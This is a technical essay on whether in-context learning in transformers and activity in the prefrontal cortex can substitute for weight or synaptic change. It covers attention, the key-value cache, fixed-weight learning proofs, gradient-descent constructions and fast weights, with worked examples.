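# Learning without weight changes: in-context learning, the prefrontal cortex, and whether activity can substitute for synaptic plasticity

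## Two places where a network can keep what it learns

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to get better at a task by using information in its current input, without any change in the strength of its connections. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this routinely. If a user types in a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often solve the next one correctly. Some neuroscientists think that brains do something similar. On their theory, slow changes in the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, build a circuit whose activity then does the fast learning. Both cases matter to a dispute about artificial intelligence, in which critics of "static architectures", networks whose connections stop changing once training ends, argue that no such system can reach the flexible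 cognition of a person or an animal. Whether they are right depends largely on how far a network's temporary activity can substitute for lasting changes in its connections.

### Weights, activations and synapses

An artificial neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its units, loosely modelled on neurons, take in numbers from other units, multiply each by a connection strength, add up the results and pass on a transformed total. The connection strengths are called weights, and the numbers passed between units are called activations. The weights carry over from one input to the next, but the network computes new activations for each input.

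Training sets a language model's weights by having it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures its error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Each weight has a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite its gradient (new weight = old weight − step size × gradient), then repeats the procedure on more text. Each step changes the network very little, and training uses a lot of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so the model in use is a fixed-weight network.

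In a brain, the nearest counterpart of a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction across which one neuron affects another. Change in that strength is called synaptic plasticity, and most neuroscientists regard its lasting forms as the basis of learning and long-term memory. The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Experimenters later found that a burst of high-frequency stimulation can cause long-term potentiation, a strengthening of the synapse that lasts for hours, and in some preparations for up to a year. Other patterns of activity weaken the synapse, an effect called long-term depression. Synapses also undergo short-term plasticity, which fades within seconds to minutes.

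Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, reviewed the evidence that synapses store memories against four tests. Learning should detectably change synapses, blocking those changes should block the learning, undoing them afterwards should erase the memory, and imposing them on an untrained animal should create a memory of something that never happened to it. Most of the support comes from blocking. The erasure results are fewer but striking. Experimenters have removed a newly learned motor skill by using light to weaken the particular connections that had strengthened during practice. Almost nobody has created a memory in an untrained animal. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the evidence is not yet conclusive, but they also found little sign that any other mechanism could store long-term memories on its own, especially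 in mammals.

*Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function* sets out the full hypothesis that plasticity at the right synapses is "both necessary and sufficient for the encoding and trace storage" of a memory. Because this is a claim about storage, it leaves open whether an animal that picks up a rule and applies it half a minute later needs a stored trace of this kind.

### What a transformer does with its input

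Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table learned during training. It also supplies information about each token's position, since the rest of the calculation would otherwise ignore word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original design and 96 in GPT-3.

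Each layer begins with attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and with its own, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A large total means a good match. After scaling these scores, the layer applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. In symbols, with query q and with keys kⱼ and values vⱼ for each token j:

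output = Σⱼ shareⱼ × vⱼ, where shareⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

and d is the length of a key. Suppose there are four tokens to compare, and that one of them has a scaled score of 4 while the other three have 0. The matching token gets a share of about 95%, so its value dominates what the layer passes on. (The literature often calls these shares "attention weights", which is confusing, because the network computes them from the input and they are activations.) A transformer runs many such comparisons side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices.

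A feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it started from. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Since later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, a model can compute these once and store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model adds one entry per layer and reads all the earlier entries. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache of Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, while the cache takes up 42 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens and would take up 328 gigabytes for a million. Somewhere past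 400,000 tokens, the cache would hold more numbers about the current text than the weights hold from all of training. A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, and *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI's current guide for developers, gives a range from the low hundred thousands to a million.

### Learning from the prompt

Four invented words can each be labeled "blue" or "green" by coin toss to make a prompt such as "velmick blue, trastin green, ordaby green, pluffin blue, trastin". The correct continuation is "green". Training could not have stored that label in the weights, because it was chosen after training. If the labels in the prompt are swapped, the correct continuation becomes "blue", and a model that follows the examples will switch its answer with no change to its weights.

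If each word is one token, attention in an early layer of a transformer can mix information about the preceding word, "trastin", into the vector for the first "green". In a later layer, the key at that position can then represent something like "comes after trastin", and its value can carry "green". When "trastin" appears again at the end, its query matches that key, and the model predicts "green". The weights supply a general procedure for looking back at what followed a word last time, but the link between "trastin" and "green" is only in the cache.

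Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, call the ordinary alternative in-weight learning, in which gradient descent changes the network's weights to reduce its errors. They illustrate in-context learning with a prompt that pairs strawberry with red and banana with yellow, and then gives plum. Unlike in the coin-toss example, the model already has the answer in its weights, and the prompt only has to make clear that colour is wanted. A prompt can therefore teach a task or point to one that the model learned in training, and you can't tell from a correct answer alone which has happened.

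Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought in-context learning to wide attention with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested the model on dozens of tasks under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained an instruction and no examples. The one-shot condition added one solved example. The few-shot condition typically included 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as would fit in the context window, followed by one unsolved case. None of the conditions used gradient descent.

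On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% in the few-shot condition. The gain is modest, as expected when the answers are already in the weights and the examples mostly show what a good answer looks like. In a more telling test, GPT-3 had to recover a word after the experimenters had inserted a random symbol or space between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Accuracy was 8.3% with an instruction alone, 45.4% after one example and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the task from the prompt, since it could hardly do the task without examples and such text is unlikely to be common on the web. They could not rule out, however, that something like it was in the training data. GPT-3 also failed some tasks outright, such as recovering words spelled backwards, where it scored 0.4% even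 with 100 examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that few-shot performance lies on a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one, and that its position probably varies by task.

Learning from examples in the prompt was a research result in 2020 and is now everyday practice. OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, both written for the companies' 2026 models, tell developers to include a few examples in their prompts.

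### An outer loop and an inner loop

A network gets its ability to learn in context from ordinary training. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and divide it into two loops. The outer loop slowly adjusts the weights over a great many tasks. The inner loop is the fast learning within a single task that those weights make possible. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to name the inner loop of a language model, whose outer loop is its training on text.

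The two loops can behave quite differently. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) studied a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from one step to the next, trained on a series of small regression problems. The inner loop needed few examples and worked by changing activations, while the outer loop needed many and worked by changing weights. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the outer loop trains a recurrent network on rewards, and the inner loop can keep learning after the weights are frozen. Gradient descent, a slow and general method, can produce an inner loop that learns in a fast and specialised way.

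An inner loop can also run on changes to connections. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) contrasts networks that store what they learn within a task in their activations with networks that store it in their connections, which change according to a built-in rule. In biological terms, the activation version has synaptic change over a lifetime as its outer loop and ongoing cortical activity as its inner loop. In the connection version, evolution is the outer loop and synaptic change over a lifetime is the inner loop. Synaptic plasticity can therefore drive either the slow outer loop or the fast inner one, so fast learning in an animal is not in itself evidence that the animal stored what it learned in activity.

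### Three meanings of "substitute"

The statement that activity can substitute for weight change, or for synaptic change, covers three claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is that activity can do some of the learning within a session, meaning one continuous context for a model or one sitting at a task for an animal. To support it, an experimenter has to show that performance improves with experience while the weights or synapses stay fixed. This is easy in a language model, because the weights are a file that can be left unchanged. GPT-3's rise from 8.3% to 67.2% is evidence of this kind, though its training data may have included the tasks. It is much harder in an animal, where the experimenter must interfere with plasticity in the right place and at the right time, then show that the animal still learns.

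One can also claim that activity achieves as much as a weight change would on the same material. The natural test is to take two copies of one model, put a set of examples in the prompt of one, train the other on the same examples, and compare the two on new questions. GPT-3's scores do not settle the claim, because they were compared with those of a different model, which had 11 billion weights and a different training history. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's few-shot accuracy was 29.9%, against 36.6% for the other model, which was trained on the task. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the other model 60.5%. Brown and colleagues chose not to train GPT-3 itself on any of these tasks. A fair comparison must also measure more than accuracy on similar questions, since two copies with the same accuracy there may still generalise differently.

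The strongest claim is that activity can replace weight change over a lifetime. It has two parts, and people usually think of the one about keeping what has been learned. Operators normally discard the cache when a session ends, but this is more a convention than a necessity. As Singh describes, they can already move caches to slower storage and reuse them when several requests begin with the same text. The cache's growth is a harder limit. Llama-3-70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes however much text the model trains on, whereas its cache grows by a third of a megabyte with every token. Without compression, a long enough working life would fill any memory.

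The other part is acquiring the ability to learn in the first place. Russin and colleagues gave a network with random weights 32 labelled examples in its input, and it could not learn from them. After training on many related tasks, the same kind of network could learn new tasks from the prompt with its weights frozen. Even in the prefrontal theory, synaptic plasticity must build the circuit before the circuit can learn through its activity. Anyone who claims that activity can replace weight change entirely must explain what else could build such a circuit.

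## Proofs that a fixed-weight network can run a learning algorithm

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the algorithms by which other networks learn through weight change. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use in 1990. As an example, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of computing a network's gradients, into a fixed-weight network. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its synaptic weights.

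### Turning a weight into a signal

While a network trains, its weights change but the rule for changing them, such as gradient descent, does not. The network and its training procedure therefore make up one system, which holds some numbers, takes in an input and a correct answer, and updates the numbers by a fixed rule. A recurrent network is the same kind of system, except that the numbers it updates are activations. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier mathematics showing that a large enough recurrent network can approximate any smooth system of this kind for a finite time, provided that the inputs stay within bounds. These systems include another network together with its training procedure.

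Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion for a single connection. At each step, a learning algorithm calculates the connection's new weight from its input, its output, the error and the old weight. A small recurrent network can do the same calculation and keep the old weight as a signal that travels round a loop. A unit that multiplies the input by this signal then replaces the original connection. No weight has to change, because the learned quantity is now an activation and the update rule is part of the wiring. A group of ordinary units can replace the multiplying unit.

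Suppose the task is to learn y = 3x from the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). A conventional learner with one weight w predicts wx, and after each pair it takes a step of gradient descent on half the squared error:

new w = w + 0.25 × (y − wx) × x

If w starts at 0, the first pair produces an error of 3, and w rises to 0.75. The learner then predicts 1.5 for the second input, where the answer is 6, so w rises by 0.25 × 4.5 × 2 = 2.25 and reaches 3.0. For a new input of 4, it predicts 12.

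In the fixed-weight version, w is the activation of a unit that feeds back into itself. The 0.25 is a fixed connection strength, and fixed wiring does the multiplications. The activation goes 0, 0.75, 3.0, just as the weight did, and the prediction is again 12. If the pairs are (1, −2) and (2, −4) instead, the activation in the same network goes 0, −0.5, −2.0, and the prediction for 4 is −8. Every connection has the same strength whether the network has learned the first task, the second or neither.

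In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), Cotter and Conwell noted that understanding a physiological network may require finding the values of fixed parameters spread throughout it. They also thought that a single mechanism of synaptic change, such as Hebb's, could probably implement many known learning algorithms. If so, even a neuroscientist who has found the synaptic rule may not know which algorithm the whole circuit runs. In *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (1993), they converted one type of network to fixed weights by feeding its variable weights in as inputs, which required only twice as many neurons.

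### Fixed-weight learners, built and trained

Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, built four such networks. Two had backpropagation wired into their connections, and two used a more efficient gradient rule that the researchers found by trying variations on the wiring. All four learned both Boolean functions (which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output) and continuous ones. Their size grew roughly in proportion to the number of synapses. Most of their weights could be somewhat off without much harm, but the weights of the loops that stored what the network had learned had to be accurate to within 0.5%. A loop with a strength of exactly 1 holds its signal indefinitely, but at 0.995, a stored value of 3 falls to about 1.8 after 100 steps. A memory held in circulating activity therefore depends on some very precise fixed connections.

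People designed the learning rules in the 1999 networks by hand. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to find one instead. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very bad one, so ordinary training could improve it. They trained networks on long sequences of examples, each sequence drawn from a different function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. It did not receive the current answer, since it could have copied that to its output. Because the function kept changing, the weights could not store any one of them, and the network could reduce its error only by learning each new function quickly.

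Two standard kinds of recurrent network failed even on the simplest set, 14 Boolean functions of two inputs. Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded. Its memory cells have loops of strength 1 and gates that control when new information enters. After training, an LSTM could learn any of the 16 two-input Boolean functions in about ten examples or fewer. A larger one, with 5,373 weights, learned quadratic functions of two variables after about 35 examples.

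In the companion paper, Younger and colleagues examined what the memory cells contained. The Boolean learner had given each of the 16 functions its own four-digit binary code. A learner trained on a family of functions with three adjustable parameters stored three continuous values. The quadratic learner also produced a signal that shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples seen, which the researchers think gave early errors more influence. The researchers did not design these representations or the shrinking signal. The four-digit code is also a reason for caution about fast learning, since it suggests that a learner can be fast because it only has to identify which function it has been given from a familiar family.

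The 2001 networks received the previous answer at every step, even after they had mastered a function. Klos and colleagues wanted networks that could continue without a teaching signal. They used 500 to 3,000 model neurons with random connections, and pretraining adjusted only the output weights. One output produced a signal, such as a wave, and another, the "context", produced a number identifying the signal. Both fed back into the network. For the simplest task, the researchers pretrained networks on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units, then froze every weight and introduced a wave with a period of 12.5. For 50 time units, or four cycles, the network received the difference between its output and the target. The researchers then cut off this error signal and held the context at its recent average, and the network kept producing the new wave.

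Klos and colleagues repeated the procedure with five other families of signals, including the chaotic Lorenz system and the movement of a pendulum whose mass was not given to the network. The networks learned from pendulums under random pushes and then predicted the response to a regular triangular push, so they had learned something about the law of motion as well as the movements they had seen. On simple waves, a fast method of learning by weight change took about as long as the networks, roughly two cycles, and ended with smaller errors. On the Lorenz system, it took about five times as long to reach similar errors. Klos and colleagues point out that their networks already had information from pretraining that the weight learner had to gather from scratch. The networks did well only within, or slightly beyond, the range of periods, masses and other properties that pretraining had covered.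 The context also had to be held steady from outside, because otherwise the activity could drift or settle into a different pattern. A brain would need a circuit to do this, and Klos and colleagues suggest that weight change might take over the job over long periods.

### A step of gradient descent in one attention layer

A transformer has no loops, but it can access its earlier inputs through attention. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent if it leaves out the softmax. This version, called linear attention, multiplies each value directly by its score, which measures how well the query matches the key.

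The learner again has one weight w, but now it sees all N examples at once. Its loss is the average of half the squared errors:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0, this is −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, so a step with learning rate η moves the weight to (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a new input is this weight times x_query. Since multiplication can be done in any order, the prediction is also

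(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x_query)

and this is what a linear attention layer computes if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x_query, its values are the yᵢ and its output matrix multiplies by η/N. Each token has to carry an example's x and y together. The weight matrices then have an easy job, which is to pick out the x part for keys and queries and the y part for values.

With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a query of 4, the scores are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8. Multiplying the values by the scores gives 3 × 4 = 12 and 6 × 8 = 48. If η is 0.4, then η/N is 0.2, and the output is 0.2 × (12 + 48) = 12. Gradient descent produces the same output by first computing a weight of 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3 and then multiplying it by the query. The attention layer makes the same prediction as a model with a weight of 3, but it never computes that weight.

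The construction extends to inputs with many components, and to a starting weight other than zero, in which case the values are errors instead of answers. Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training produces it. They trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions of ten variables, with ten examples in each prompt. On 10,000 new functions, its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. The trained weights also matched the hand-built ones almost perfectly after correction for an arbitrary scale factor, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer's accuracy fell along with that of gradient descent.

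### Softmax, depth and nonlinearity

Real transformers use softmax, which breaks the exact match. In the example, softmax turns the scores 4 and 8 into shares of about 1.8% and 98.2%, so the output is 5.95, a weighted average of the answers 3 and 6. If the query doubles to 8, the correct answer doubles to 24, but the softmax output only rises to 6.00. When the scores are small, each share is roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to the score, so a second attention head can approximately restore the match by subtracting the constant. von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces this solution. One softmax head could not match gradient descent, and two came much closer but still fell short. Layer normalisation, the rescaling of token vectors that most transformers use, also made the match worse.

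Softmax does help with copying. The construction needs a question and its answer in the same token, but ordinary text puts them in different ones. When the researchers put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer transformer learned to merge them in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. They could not get this to work without softmax in the first layer.

Each additional layer performs another step of gradient descent. The attention layer updates the example tokens as well as the query, replacing each answer with the part the current model still gets wrong, and the next layer fits these remainders. With a smaller step of 0.1, the first layer in the example predicts 6 and leaves remainders of 1.5 and 3. The second layer adds 3, for a prediction of 9, and a third brings it to 10.5, halving the error each time. Trained networks with several layers did better than this, matching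 a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer. The transformation makes the loss curve more evenly in different directions, so each step makes more progress.

So far the layer can only learn straight-line relationships. The feed-forward step removes this limit by computing features of the input before attention does its regression. If the task is y = 3x² and the feed-forward step computes x², then y is a straight-line function of that feature. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random heights and phases, ten points at a time, and found that a trained transformer behaved much like a network that takes one gradient step on its last layer only. In this account, the weights fix the features, and learning in context means finding a new combination of them.

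### Whether training finds the algorithm

Cotter and Conwell's theorem and the attention construction prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven formal theories of what transformers can do with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. The theories were usually right when they predicted that a task would be hard, but much less reliable when they predicted that it would be easy, often because those predictions rested on handcrafted constructions. Small transformers could not fit their training examples on parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Altabaa and colleagues suspect an obstacle in training, because a limit on what transformers can express would not explain the failure.

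*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that, for linear regression, training a single linear attention layer with an idealised form of gradient descent brings it to the best weights available for its training problems. The layer still fails when the inputs come from a different distribution, because its step is fixed. In the example, the step of 0.2 is exactly right for inputs of 1 and 2. With the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 9), which also fit y = 3x, the same layer predicts 0.2 × (12 + 108) = 24, twice the correct answer, because the right step for these inputs is 0.1. Least squares, which chooses the weight with the smallest total squared error, would adjust automatically.

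A transformer that fails on unfamiliar inputs could therefore still be running gradient descent with a fixed step size. Unfamiliar answers make a better test. If every answer in the prompt is ten times larger, gradient descent starting from zero produces a prediction exactly ten times larger, for any step size and number of steps. The single linear layer passed this sort of test, but larger transformers have done badly on it. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 5 unknowns and 20 equations. It was far more brittle than gradient descent when the distribution of the answers changed and the inputs stayed similar. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers that had done well on ten-variable regression collapsed when the answers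 were simply rescaled.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), transformers trained on 20-variable linear functions stayed close to least squares and got worse only gradually on unfamiliar prompts. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether such networks learn an algorithm, and cites work by Hill and colleagues, who think they have instead memorised features of their training distribution. Some networks may be running an algorithm that nobody intended. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a transformer layer trained to copy plain gradient descent on problems with yes-or-no answers ends up performing normalised gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a hand-built transformer that solves least squares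 by formula and a trained one that appears to get its answers some other way.

The training data can determine whether a network learns the right algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can work out whether two points in a network of links are connected, provided no shortest path is longer than 3 to the power L. Training on problems within that limit produced the exact algorithm, while training on problems beyond it produced a crude rule based on how many links each point has. It seems that training often finds some way of learning from examples, but one that may work well only on tasks like those in the training data. All these neural networks are small compared with language models, and whether large models do anything similar is a separate empirical question.

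### Room for what is learned

The proofs also assume that the activations have enough capacity. One number can hold what a learner gets from any number of examples of y = 3x, but a learner needs about p numbers for p unknown coefficients. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, made this precise for one-layer linear attention and for a simple state-space model, a modern relative of the recurrent network that compresses the past into a fixed-size state. They measured how much each network's total squared error exceeded that of the best possible predictor. If the network's width is below p, this excess grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, so a longer context does not help. Once the width reaches p, the excess can grow as slowly as the square root of the length. Extra width does not improve that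 rate, because these simple networks weigh each piece of evidence only by how long ago it arrived. They cannot take smaller steps as evidence builds up, which the quadratic learner of 2001 apparently did.

Storing arbitrary facts takes more memory than storing a linear function. If a coin toss decides the label of each of 1,000 words, there are 2^1000 possible sets of labels, so a network that can recall any label needs at least 1,000 bits of state. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves that any recurrent model that can recall associations from its input needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the input's length. A transformer meets this requirement because its cache grows with every token.

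Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, proved that for every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, there is a recurrent network of fixed size and fixed weights that approximates the function to any desired accuracy if it runs for long enough. Longer running time can therefore sometimes replace a larger network. But each function has its own network, whose weights already encode the function, and running longer only computes it more accurately. The theorem does not show that a fixed-weight network can learn a new function from examples.

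### Where the weights come from

People who already knew backpropagation set the weights of the fixed-weight learners of 1990 and 1999. The quadratic learner of 2001 needed 25,000 training passes through 128 functions, with 100 examples of each at first and 1,000 later, or between 320 million and 3.2 billion presentations in total. The trained network could learn a new quadratic function from 35 examples. The variety of training tasks also matters. When von Oswald and colleagues trained their linear attention layer on a fixed set of 128 tasks, it did not learn to behave like gradient descent, but with several thousand tasks it matched gradient descent almost perfectly.

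## Whether a transformer's context memory is activity or synaptic change

A transformer's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt, so whatever it learns from the prompt must be in its activations. The implications for neuroscience are less clear, because the key-value cache resembles both neural activity and synapses. The model computes the cache from the input, but the cache then persists, and each new token passes through it much as a signal passes through a set of connections. Transformers are evidence that activity can substitute for synaptic change if the cache's closest counterpart in the brain is a pattern of firing. If the closest counterpart is instead a set of rapidly changing synapses, they are evidence that one kind of synaptic change can substitute for another.

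### A weight matrix that the input writes

The linear attention layer that learned y = 3x never computed a weight, because it compared each query with the keys before it used the values. If it multiplied each value by its key first, the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) would give a total of 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3 before any query arrived. The layer could then discard both pairs and keep only the total, which would function as a weight because the layer would multiply every later query by it.

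When keys and values are vectors, the total becomes a matrix W. Each token adds the outer product of its value v and its key k, which is a grid of numbers in which every entry is one component of the value times one component of the key:

new W = old W + v φ(k)ᵀ

output = W φ(q)

Here φ is a fixed function that partly replaces the softmax, and the formula omits a normalising factor. Researchers call the entries of W fast weights because the current input rewrites them, whereas training sets the slow weights that produce the keys, values and queries. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that linear attention is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to program the fast weights of another network. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural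 Nets* (2022) describes the update as a Hebb-style rule with a learning rate of 1, meaning that each connection changes by the product of the signals at its two ends.

A matrix of fixed size can hold only so much, and a rule that only adds has trouble with corrections. Suppose that a prompt labels "trastin" green and later relabels it blue, and that the network represents green as 1, blue as −1 and the word as a key of length 1. Adding both writes gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is no label at all. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the additive rule with one based on the delta rule, a classic learning rule that writes only the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns:

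new W = old W + β × (v − old W k) kᵀ

With β equal to 1, the second write is −1 − 1 = −2, and the stored label becomes −1, or blue. The network also learns to choose β, the step size, for each write. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains that this rule replaced the additive one because the additive version has limited memory. Apart from its symbols, the formula is the same one that the conventional learner of y = 3x used to change its single weight. A network of this kind therefore applies a textbook rule for weight change while its trained weights stay fixed.

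Most language models use softmax, which doesn't allow the same regrouping. Softmax is applied after the query is compared with the keys, so the model has to keep every key and value separately. The cache still amounts to two matrices, which grow with every token. One has the keys as its rows and turns a query into scores, and the other has the values as its columns and turns the softmaxed scores into an output.

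Finkbeiner and Neftci (2024), in *On-Chip Learning via Transformer In-Context Learning*, implemented this description in hardware. They ran a small transformer on Loihi 2, an Intel chip that imitates networks of neurons and can change its connection strengths while it runs. When a new token arrived, the chip wrote the token's key and value, which a graphics processor would store as activations, into the strengths of its artificial synapses, using rules that needed only signals available at each synapse. The network had to identify handwritten characters after seeing one example of each of five candidates. It scored 86.1% on this set-up, against 93.1% in ordinary arithmetic. With five examples of each candidate, the scores were 96.3% and 97.3%. These numbers are rough, because Finkbeiner and Neftci used at most 256 test tasks on the chip and ran two of the four layers on an ordinary processor.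 They attribute the gap to deployment, including the chip's low-precision arithmetic.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network whose activations served as the weight. All the tiny networks shared the same trained weights. The system could learn to imitate backpropagation, and it then learned to classify images without explicitly calculating gradients. It could also develop its own learning algorithm on some image datasets and apply it to others. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wrote that the design blurs "the distinction between a weight and an activation".

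Activations and weights still differ in number, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber also point out. A fully connected recurrent network of N neurons has N activations to store what it learns, but about N² weights. With 1,000 neurons, that is 1,000 activations and about a million weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think this imbalance leads ordinary recurrent networks to use their weights to store solutions to particular tasks instead of a general way of learning. Their own system had about 2,400 trained weights and 257,200 activations that could change as it learned. A brain circuit that kept its context only in firing would have the same limited storage, while one that kept it in synapses would not.

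### Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

Linear attention can build a matrix from the context by summing over the context tokens before multiplying by the query. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, even with ordinary attention, a transformer block that reads a context gives the same output as one that doesn't read it but has different feed-forward weights.

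Let a be the vector that attention produces for a query when there is no context, and let d be the change that the context makes, so that attention with the context produces a + d. The feed-forward step starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, which gives W(a + d). To get the same result from a alone, someone would have to add a patch M to the weights such that (W + M)a = W(a + d), or more simply Ma = Wd. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

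M = (W d) aᵀ / |a|²

provided that a is not zero. It works because aᵀ times a is |a|², which cancels the denominator and leaves Wd. The patch is a matrix of rank one, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row, just like one write to a fast-weight matrix.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the feed-forward step receives (1, 1). The formula gives a patch with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the patched weights have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying these weights by a gives (1, 1), as required.

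Now take a second query, for which attention without context produces (0, 1). Multiplying the same patch by this vector gives (0, 0), so the patch has no effect. If the context changes the second query's vector by (1, 0), reproducing that change requires a different patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Dherin and colleagues proved that, in general, a patch doesn't change the weights' effect on any vector at right angles to its a.

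The sum of the two patches serves both queries in this example, because their vectors are at right angles. But the combined weights, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), also determine the output for every other query. For a third query with the vector (1, 1), they give (2, 2), a change of (1, 1). If the real context has no effect on that query, the combined patch is wrong. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed change to the weights cannot in general reproduce a context exactly. It can approximate one, however. For a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they fitted a single patch to as many as 100 queries at once. As the number of queries rose, the patch's error on new queries came closer to its error on the fitted ones.

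In linear attention, d is the query multiplied by the sum of the value-key outer products, so the context contributes a single matrix that is the same for all queries. The patch still varies with the query because it changes the feed-forward weights, which receive only the output of attention, so the query's effect must be built into those weights.

### What "implicit" means

Dherin and colleagues call the patch an implicit weight update, meaning that the model never computes it. The patched calculation would give the same output as the real one, but the hardware does not perform it. The model does not compute d either. An analyst finds it by running attention twice, once with the context and once without.

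The theorem's generality also limits what it can show about learning. It holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including the random ones before training, so even a network that can't learn anything from its input has implicit weight updates. It doesn't depend on attention either, since it applies equally to a recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues show that successive patches follow the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss.

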